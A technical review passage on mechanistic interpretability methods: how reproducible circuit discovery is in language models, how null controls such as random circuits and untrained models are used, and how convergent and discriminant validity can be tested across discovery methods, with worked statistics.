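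When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, using statements that named the layers but not the size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because every circuit of 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same answer, and pairs of these make up about 40% of the comparison. Without those pairs, the flip rate would be about 45%, where the maximum for three possible answers is 67%. So even with circuits of equal size, two analysts would often place the behaviour in different parts of the model.

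Part of this remaining disagreement is probably legitimate, because the comparison still mixes different ablations, and Miller and colleagues showed that these can require different circuits. Holding the size, the ablation and the corrupted prompts fixed together would show how much analysts disagree when they ask the same question.

The study is also limited because it is a preprint by one author and covers one model and one task. The threshold rule eliminated only 0.3% of circuits under comprehensiveness, a metric that usually measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed, but 63% to 78% under the other three metrics. So 52% of the remaining circuits used comprehensiveness, compared with a planned 25%. According to the paper, dated 12 August 2026, a replication on Pythia-160M is pre-registered but not yet run, and will be reported whatever the result.

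### Many explanations can fit one network

Different circuits may still be versions of one mechanism. Whether researchers can tell depends partly on how many explanations their criteria allow. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted those explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These two ways always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

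The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that answered perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logical steps. Second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry out the algorithms' steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for both algorithms.

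As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These counts show that zero error and perfect IIA are not enough to identify a mechanism, but they don't show that a network has thousands of mechanisms. A circuit with an unnecessary edge can still have zero error, so many of the 85 circuits may share the same working core and differ only in their extra parts. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some of these, but Méloux and colleagues report that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also note that a researcher who only needs to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

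XOR is unusually easy to explain in many different ways, because without noise it has only four possible inputs. A language model gives researchers many more ways to tell two explanations apart, but it also has far more circuits to choose from. For larger networks, the paper gives only an example, an image classifier trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

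### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues base their claim that different circuits can be one mechanism mainly on a copying task. A model sees a sequence of random words, then sees the first five again and must predict the word that followed them. The researchers divided the words into four groups by how common they were and added a fifth condition with a natural mix. Using ACDC, they found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

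The circuits' average overlap ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. Circuits from the same condition overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more than circuits from different conditions. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on new samples, not from how common the words were.

The strongest evidence that the differences were harmless comes from an experiment that started with the edges found in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition. If these extra edges were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

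In every model but the smallest, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions was enough to close at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy. The models therefore seem to need enough of these edges, but not one particular set.

The team also checked that their procedure could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt: copy a word from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and disabling the MLPs there impaired only lookup. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, but it might miss smaller ones.

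Another result makes two fully separate copying routes unlikely. When the researchers removed a circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy was zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below 0.5% for the rest. If the model had a second, independent route, it should have kept working.

Their interchange test is less convincing. They swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and the model gave the answer from the other prompt at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But they chose the location where swapping worked best, which was usually near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in one model). By then, the activations may already contain the answer. If so, the swaps show only that the model stores its answers in the same format for both kinds of prompt, and it may still compute them differently.

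The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. Results from a second task, subject-verb agreement, support this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

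These experiments mostly changed the prompts and made few changes to the analysis settings. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three but hardly affected how well the extra edges transferred. Changing the attribution method had a much larger effect. In the largest model, ACDC circuits had an accuracy of 88%, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size had 2%. Circuits with such different accuracies are not interchangeable, so the finding that different edges do the same thing does not necessarily hold for circuits found with different methods.

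### Is agreement on correct answers a fair test?

Mahale addresses this objection directly by checking whether circuits answer the same prompts correctly. Two circuits agree on a prompt if both are right or both are wrong. On average, they agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This is probably true of the collection as a whole, but kappa is a poor test of whether two circuits share a mechanism.

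Two very accurate circuits can have a kappa near zero. Suppose each answers 98 of 100 prompts correctly and they fail on different ones. They agree on 96% of prompts, but chance agreement is also about 96% (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is about zero. All four failures could be on prompts where a tiny difference changed the answer.

Very poor circuits can also produce low agreement. At some sizes, average accuracy was only 51%. If two circuits contain the same weak mechanism but ablation distorts each one heavily in a different way, their answers will look unrelated. In that case, low agreement shows that neither circuit works well.

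The prompts may also have differed. In Mahale's study the seed determines which prompts are sampled, and most pairs of circuits have different seeds. The paper does not describe a common set of prompts used to test all the circuits. Without one, the comparison would match outputs for different prompts, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did.

Mahale's result for circuits of moderate accuracy would be harder to dismiss if the prompts were the same. Kappa was below 0.05 at every circuit size, but circuits that share a mechanism and work fairly well should tend to fail on the same prompts.

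Bayat Makou and colleagues found higher agreement, of 78% to 93% in all but the smallest model, but they did not correct it for chance. Their circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96% in these models, so circuits that failed independently would still agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. Measured against that baseline, their circuits are hardly more alike than Mahale's. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore the edges that helped in every condition, not the per-prompt agreement.

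High agreement between two circuits' outputs would not show that they use the same algorithm either. Two different algorithms for XOR give the same output on every input, and a model that memorised a table could agree perfectly with one that follows a rule.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would compare working circuits that different settings produced for the same question. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the test could go as follows.

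1. Fix the corrupted prompts, the ablation and the metric. Vary only the attribution method and the aggregation, and build circuits of equal size.
2. Keep the circuits that reach at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on new prompts.
3. Run them all on one common set of prompts and correlate their logit differences. This uses more information than right and wrong answers and still works when accuracy is high.
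4. For each pair, score the shared edges alone. Then add the edges unique to one circuit, and separately those unique to the other, and compare which prompts improve.
5. In each circuit, replace the signal that says which name is repeated with the signal from a prompt in which the other name is repeated. Check whether the answer switches.
6. Repeat the steps on models trained to use one known mechanism and on models trained to use two.

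If two circuits share a mechanism, their logit differences should correlate about as strongly as those of circuits found by repeating the search with the same settings. The edges found in only one circuit should help on the same prompts as the edges found only in the other, and swapping the signal should switch the answer in both. If one circuit solves the task but doesn't respond to the swap, it probably uses another mechanism.

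The results from step 6 would give these measurements for each case. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with different ablations and measure how much more the circuits diverge. Some disagreement is expected there, because changing the ablation changes the question being asked.

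## Comparing a circuit with controls that should fail

Two analysts can agree on a circuit and both be wrong, because some procedures return a good score even when there is nothing to find. To check for this, researchers run the same procedure on a control, a case where it should fail, and compare the scores.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots seemed by chance to respond to the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

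One control gives a single number to compare with. Many controls give a null distribution, the spread of scores to expect when there is nothing to find. If a researcher runs B controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as well as the real result) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 100 controls match the real score, p is 3/101, or 0.03. With 20 controls, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the usual 5% level.

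Each control tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|
| Random circuit of the same size | Almost any set of that many edges would do |
| Circuit for another task | The circuit consists of general machinery that many tasks need |
| Random directions in the activations | The effect of a swap doesn't depend on finding the right direction |
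| Untrained model | The score comes from the input, the architecture or the analysis tool, not from what the model learned |
| Task with arbitrary labels | The tool can memorise the answers by itself |

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a circuit would pass the others. For example, a circuit made of components that many tasks use would easily beat random circuits on IOI, but a circuit for another task might score just as well on IOI.

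### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned several of these comparisons into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the data would be improbable under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | How far the observed share is from 50% | Binomial |
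| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | A general measure of dependence (HSIC) | The same measure after shuffling the scores between prompts |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a superfluous edge, over 90% of the time | Share of superfluous edges whose removal matters less | Edges from random paths added to the circuit |
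| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | 100 random circuits |

Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had the required number of edges. This is a fairer control than individual edges chosen at random, which might not connect to anything.

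The first three tests are strict, and a circuit passes them if the null hypothesis is not rejected. Six circuits were tested. Two belong to compiled transformers, whose true circuits are known. The others include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence of text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which it beats the model |
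|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | – |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass | 10% |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail | 7% |

It is doubtful whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in their main text, but they write in their appendix that only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from superfluous ones.

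A circuit can also fail the equivalence test despite closely matching the model, because the test counts how often the circuit does better than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail because it never did better than the model, while one that was far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

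Passing a test can also be weak evidence, because small datasets make it harder to reject any hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset had only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure.

The minimality failures are more informative. The Greater-Than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit did after losing about 20%. Both circuits therefore include many edges that the faithfulness score doesn't depend on.

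In the sufficiency test, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits for the null hypothesis to be rejected at the 5% level. All four circuits from trained models met this threshold. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did so even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two did so against random circuits with 30%.

Even a large random circuit can perform worse than the circuit being tested because it's likely to miss something essential. If it included each edge independently with a probability of 90%, it would contain all of a given set of 100 edges only about once in 38,000 tries. Outperforming random circuits is therefore an easy test, which a circuit with half of the right edges and many useless ones might also pass.

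The result of the partial necessity test depended on where the random circuits came from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

For IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues also found that replacing the whole model's activations with those from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This may be because a fully corrupted IOI run contains neither "Mary" nor "John" and so favours neither, whereas removing only the circuit may leave parts that push towards the wrong name. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

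*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, and extends the approach to probes and other methods. Its main addition is a control that tests whether an analysis would give similar results on a model that had learned nothing. Shi and colleagues' tests can't show this because they compared circuits within one trained model.

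### How much two random circuits overlap

The overlap between circuits needs a chance level as well. Suppose two random circuits each contain k of a model's E edges. Each edge in the first has a k/E chance of being in the second, so they share k²/E edges on average. The number of edges in at least one of them is then 2k − k²/E on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives the approximate Jaccard index to expect by chance:

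(k²/E) / (2k − k²/E) = k / (2E − k)

Two circuits of 200 edges each, chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, would share about 1.2 edges on average. Their Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) would be about 200 / 64,782, or 0.003. For circuits of 10,000 edges each, the chance level is 0.18.

Mahale reports that the circuits in his study of analysis settings had an average overlap of 0.14, about 45 times chance. But he compares an average over circuits of all sizes with the chance level for circuits of 200 edges, the median size. The average includes many pairs of very large circuits, which overlap a lot by chance. For circuits of different sizes j and k, the formula for chance overlap is jk / (E(j + k) − jk), where E is the total number of edges they are drawn from. Applying it to every pair in the study gives an average chance level of about 0.023,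 so the observed overlap is about six times chance.

Even this may be too generous, because it assumes every edge is equally likely to enter a random circuit. Méloux and colleagues found only 464 different edges across 330 Greater-Than circuits. Two random sets of 20 of these edges would have an overlap of 0.022, about 70 times the chance level for sets drawn from the whole model. So a search could easily beat the usual chance level just by narrowing the model down to a few hundred plausible edges.

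### Why random circuits must have the same size

Mahale also compared the flip rate of the discovered circuits (how often two of them lead to different statements) with that of random circuits. For each discovered circuit, he drew the same number of edges at random, and he repeated this 1,000 times. The discovered circuits had a flip rate of 73% and the random ones 68%, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable than chance. The result reversed when he compared only circuits of the same size, with 27% for the discovered circuits and 42% for the random ones.

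Only about a fifth of all pairs have equal sizes, so the pooled result depends mostly on pairs with unequal sizes. From the published figures, one can calculate that these pairs produced different statements 85% of the time for discovered circuits and 74% for random ones:

- Discovered: 0.206 × 0.275 + 0.794 × 0.850 = 0.73
- Random: 0.206 × 0.423 + 0.794 × 0.743 = 0.68

The random circuits did better on unequal sizes because the statements depend on which components a circuit touches. Random sets of 1,000 and 10,000 edges both touch all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs, so they lead to the same statement. Large random circuits are therefore perfectly reliable by this measure, even though they are not valid descriptions of how the model works.

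Comparing circuits of the same size removes this distortion from the overall result, but that result still combines very different cases. Although the table groups sizes together, each comparison is between circuits of exactly the same size.

| Edges in the circuit | Share of same-size pairs | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 5% | 43% | 69% |
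| 500 to 2,000 | 3% | 52% | 3% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the discovered circuits' advantage comes from circuits of 10 edges. Without those, the overall flip rates would be 7.4% for discovered circuits and 7.7% for random ones. There is good evidence that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 edges, since this holds at every size tested in that range. The statements about larger circuits are too coarse to support a comparison.

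### What an untrained model can score

A random circuit tests whether the choice of edges matters, and an untrained model tests whether training matters. Researchers usually make the untrained model by keeping the architecture and randomizing the weights.

An untrained network can't be used directly as a control for some scores. An untrained GPT-2 small, for example, has no real preference between "Mary" and "John", so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio would be close to zero. Untrained networks are more useful as controls for methods that look for information in activations, such as probes and IIA, because a random network can pass on much of the information in its input.

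*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this in three experiments with probes. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer. But when the same probes ran on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, the trained model was not significantly better at any layer. At the 5% level, this means that at least five of the random copies matched or beat the trained model at each layer. The trained model's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

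The second experiment predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random models. The other layers may still contain the information, because the word alone is often enough to guess whether it's a noun or a verb, and random layers preserve which word it is. Comparing BERT with random models helps separate what it computes from what was already in its input.

The third experiment tested how well the activations of Pythia-160M predict the latitude and longitude of places. The control kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more. So the model's layers add geographical structure, but much less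 than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Because the embeddings are also trained, this control measures what the layers add, not whether the model learned any geography.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce apparently interpretable features from randomly initialised transformers, as Heap and colleagues found in 2025 work cited by the same paper. The part-of-speech result suggests one explanation. If a random layer preserves the identity of each word, an autoencoder could extract a feature that responds to a single word, which a reader would find easy to interpret. Being easy to interpret would then be poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute, though this would not make the features of trained models meaningless.

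### When the analysis tool solves the task

The concern that a measuring tool might produce the result itself goes back to research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Suppose a large probe scores 92% on parts of speech and 88% on arbitrary labels, while a small one scores 90% and 65%. The small probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points compared with the large probe's 4, so its result is much better evidence about the model.

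IIA has the same problem when it relies on a flexible alignment map. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the proposed variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two runs, then converts the result back into activations. A linear map can only rotate or reflect the activations, but a non-linear map can rearrange them in complicated ways.

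Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any required output. The map can then read the input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and write activations that make the network produce it.

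The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so they tried to find one for IOI in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable was whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name. Non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA even in randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 steps.

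With linear maps, IIA rose roughly as the model's own ability did and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Linear maps are therefore much more informative, but they also need a control. Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

They see a dilemma, because restricting the test to linear maps could miss real mechanisms if models represent some variables non-linearly, but without the restriction the test can't fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. This makes the restriction seem less likely to miss real mechanisms,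 but most searches have assumed linearity, so they could easily have missed such a variable.

Testing on new data can expose some of these false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as a probe memorises arbitrary labels. Keeping some names out of the fitting is therefore an easy safeguard. It doesn't replace a comparison with an untrained model, because a map could learn a general rule that the model doesn't use.

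### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fits a map to a trained model and tests it on 400 new prompt pairs. Swapping the directions the map identifies has the predicted effect on 192 pairs, an IIA of 0.48. Swapping the same number of random directions has the predicted effect on 152 pairs, or 0.38. Repeating the whole procedure, including fitting the map, on an untrained model gives 132 pairs, or 0.33.

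The differences are 0.10 and 0.15. Because all three tests use the same prompt pairs, their intervals should take the pairing into account. If only the real swap works on b pairs and only the control works on c, the difference is d = (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(((b + c)/n − d²) / n)

Suppose b is 72 and c is 32 for the random directions. The standard error is then 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15. If b is 100 and c is 40 for the untrained model, the standard error is 0.029 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.21.

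These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of prompts. Other random directions or another untrained model would have given different scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 between sets of random directions and 0.05 between untrained models. The table includes this variation as well, assuming that the average control score stays the same as the researcher adds controls.

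| Control | Difference | Prompts only | With one control | With 20 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Untrained model | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

Both differences are above zero, so the fitted directions matter more than random ones, and training contributes to the score. But with only one control of each kind, the advantage over random directions could be anywhere from negligible to twice the estimate.

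Random directions may score as high as 0.38 because some prompt pairs have the same value of the proposed variable in both prompts. For these pairs, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that does nothing succeeds. If such pairs make up 38% of the total, and the real swap also succeeds on all of them, it changes the answer as predicted on only 0.10 / 0.62 of the rest, or about one pair in six.

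## Agreement between methods and separation between tasks

Even if a circuit beats every control, many of its edges may be there only because of the method that found it. One way to check is to look for the circuit again with a different method. If both methods pick out the same parts of the model, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the result. But this agreement is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to one task if both methods pick out those parts for every task.

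### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists face the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety, which have no measurement that everyone accepts as correct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a test of such a quality has to be validated by checking a network of predictions. For example, students who score high on an anxiety test should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, but their scores should have little to do with their social class. If two tests of the same quality fail to correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the quality itself, and psychologists can't tell which from the correlation alone.

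Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure with two requirements. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same thing. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different things give different results. A test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s met neither requirement. Three of its parts correlated on average only 0.28 with one another, but 0.33 with parts of a general mental ability test that used other kinds of question.

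Two measurements can also correlate because they share a method. In a 1934 study, pupils rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure both. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy and the test scores for courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The pupils' ratings probably reflected their general impression of each classmate. Campbell and Fiske found that the method usually contributed more to scores than the trait did.

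### The matrix for circuits

A multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of measurements of several traits by several methods. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website that has not been peer reviewed, adapts the matrix to circuits by replacing traits with tasks and psychological tests with circuit discovery methods. The matrix then contains four kinds of comparison, depending on whether the two measurements share a task, a method, both or neither.

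| Task | Method | Campbell and Fiske's name | What the value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, repeated | Reliability | How repeatable the measurement is |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | Convergent validity |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | What the method adds, plus any real similarity between the tasks |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | The background level of similarity |

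Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. In terms of circuits, they are:

1. Different methods agree on the same task clearly more than zero.
2. They agree more on the same task than on different tasks.
3. Two methods agree more on one task than one method's results agree across two tasks.
4. The pattern of similarity between tasks is the same whichever methods produced it.

Mechanistic Validity also requires one method's results for two different tasks to be more alike than results that differ in both task and method. This is a strange requirement, because a method's own bias would produce that extra similarity. If the methods had no effect of their own on the results, the two similarities would be equal.

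Suppose a team scores every attention head in GPT-2 small for its importance to IOI and to Greater-Than, using both EAP-IG and a method that examines only the model's weights. They get these correlations between the scores.

| | IOI, EAP-IG | Greater-Than, EAP-IG | IOI, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, EAP-IG | 0.60 | | |
| IOI, weights | 0.45 | 0.10 | |
| Greater-Than, weights | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

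Each method's scores for the two tasks have a correlation of 0.60, while scores from the two methods have a correlation of 0.45, so knowing the method tells us more about a head's score than knowing the task. The correlation between methods is still well above the background level of 0.10, even though the methods are very different.

We can estimate how much more by treating each score as the sum of four independent parts: the head's general importance, its importance for this task, the method's tendency to score it highly, and a remainder. Scores that share neither task nor method have only general importance in common, so general importance accounts for 10% of the variance. Sharing the task adds 35 percentage points and sharing the method adds 50, which leaves 5% for the remainder.

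Other explanations are possible:

- **The tasks really share heads.** This would normally raise the 0.10 as well, because both methods should detect the shared heads. It could produce these numbers only if each method detected a different set of them.
- **The methods answer different questions.** Different types of ablation, for instance, can require different circuits.
- **The task isn't a single thing.** If the model uses one mechanism for some prompts and another for the rest, each method may favour a different one.
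- **One method is much noisier than the other.** This can lower the agreement between methods while the other method's results remain similar across tasks.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a single task may involve more than one mechanism. When it applied existing discovery methods to datasets that mixed two tasks with distinct mechanisms, the methods returned a single circuit. It proposes grouping prompts by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit in each group.

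The values in the example have to be correlations, because Jaccard indices between circuits of equal size could not take these values. With 100 edges in each circuit, an index of 0.60 means 75 shared edges and an index of 0.45 means about 62. At least 37 edges of the EAP-IG circuit for IOI would then also appear in both the EAP-IG circuit for Greater-Than and the weight-based circuit for IOI. Those two circuits share neither task nor method, but their Jaccard index would be at least 37/163, or 0.23. A high background level in Jaccard indices can therefore result from high values in the other comparisons alone.

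### How noise lowers agreement

Two noisy measurements of the same thing can't agree perfectly. If their errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For example, if the true correlation between two methods is 0.9 and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.58. A researcher unaware of the noise might conclude that the methods agree only moderately.

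Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root estimates the true correlation. In the 1934 study, the reliabilities were 0.82 for rated courtesy and 0.28 for the word-association measure, so the observed correlation of 0.13 becomes an estimated 0.27. The word-association measure was very noisy, but noise explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Noise can also change which correlation is larger. Suppose method A has a reliability of 0.9 and method B a reliability of 0.4. Their true correlation on IOI is 0.7, and method A's results for IOI and Greater-Than have a true correlation of 0.5. The observed correlations are 0.7 × √0.36 = 0.42 between methods and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 between tasks, so method A appears to fail a test that it would pass without noise.

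In the example with EAP-IG and weights, the task still matters less than the method after correcting for reliability. If the two methods have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 on both tasks, the correction raises their agreement on the same task from 0.45 to 0.69. But it also raises the correlation between tasks from 0.60 to 1.00 for the first method and to 0.86 for the second.

More prompts can reduce the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Mechanistic Validity recommends for this, predicts the reliability of a measurement with n times as many prompts:

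new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the number of prompts raises reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.82. Two methods with a true correlation of 0.9 would then have an observed correlation of 0.71 instead of 0.58.

The correction for noise is inaccurate when the two methods' errors are correlated. If both methods use the same prompts, an unusual sample pushes their scores in the same direction, and the correction then exaggerates the true agreement. Using separate samples of prompts avoids this. Estimates of reliability are also uncertain, so corrected correlations can exceed 1. Psychologists now often estimate the error-free correlations with a statistical model of the whole correlation matrix. Marsh et al. (accepted October 2025) use such correlations to extend Campbell and Fiske's framework.

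The formula applies to correlations, not to Jaccard indices. For circuits, a researcher can instead compare the overlap between two methods' circuits with the overlap between circuits that the same method finds on different prompts. In the bootstrap test by Méloux and colleagues, EAP-IG's IOI circuits in GPT-2 small overlapped with one another by 0.67 on average. An overlap of 0.60 with another method's circuit would therefore be almost as high as one could expect.

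### Which methods count as different

Campbell and Fiske described reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity. Most comparisons between circuit discovery methods involve similar methods, so agreement between them is mainly evidence of reliability.

EAP and EAP-IG approximate patching every edge. Hanna and colleagues compared their scores with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP. These correlations depend heavily on the few edges with large effects, and when they compared the ranking of all edges, EAP was closer to patching than EAP-IG was. Both comparisons measure only how well the methods approximate patching. If patching itself is misleading, because the corrupted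 prompts are badly chosen or because ablation distorts the inputs to the circuit, a good approximation will be misleading in the same way.

A method can also lose its independence by using another method's results. Campbell and Fiske compared ratings of trainee psychologists made by assessment staff, by teammates and by the trainees themselves. For assertiveness, the staff and teammate ratings had a correlation of 0.71, while the self-ratings had correlations of only 0.48 and 0.46 with the other two. One reason for the higher agreement may be that the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Circuit researchers introduce a similar dependence when they find heads by patching and then try to confirm them with a second technique applied only to those heads.

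Examining the model's weights is a more independent approach. A head's weights determine what it writes to the residual stream when it attends to a given token. Researchers can therefore calculate whether a head that attends to "Mary" would raise the logit of "Mary" without running the model on any prompt. To provide convergent evidence, they would have to do this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and identify the IOI heads without using patching results. Even then the methods would not be fully independent, because researchers know to look for name-copying heads partly from patching studies.

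Other methods follow information through the model as it runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe one called ACC++, which traces a prompt's circuit from a single run of the model by analysing the weights that control attention. ACC++ requires no patching, but it still relies on prompts, as EAP-IG does, so a poor choice of prompts could make the results of both methods misleading.

Mechanistic Validity suggests that a Jaccard index above 0.6 between independent methods is strong evidence of convergence, and that one below 0.3 is a warning. These thresholds are hard to use on their own because they don't account for how much the methods agree on different tasks.

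### A test on six tasks

No published matrix for circuits appears to use clearly independent methods and fill in every kind of comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) comes closest. It covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. It uses two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient in the EAP formula with a signal that divides credit for the output among the components, layer by layer.

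A task's circuit contained the attention heads and MLPs whose scores ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. EAP-IG therefore fails the third of Campbell and Fiske's requirements by a wide margin, even though the two methods have much in common.

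Noise is unlikely to be the main reason the two methods disagree. For a typical model and task, the circuit covered 89% of the components chosen for a single prompt with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. Within a task, each method chose fairly consistent components, but these differed between the methods.

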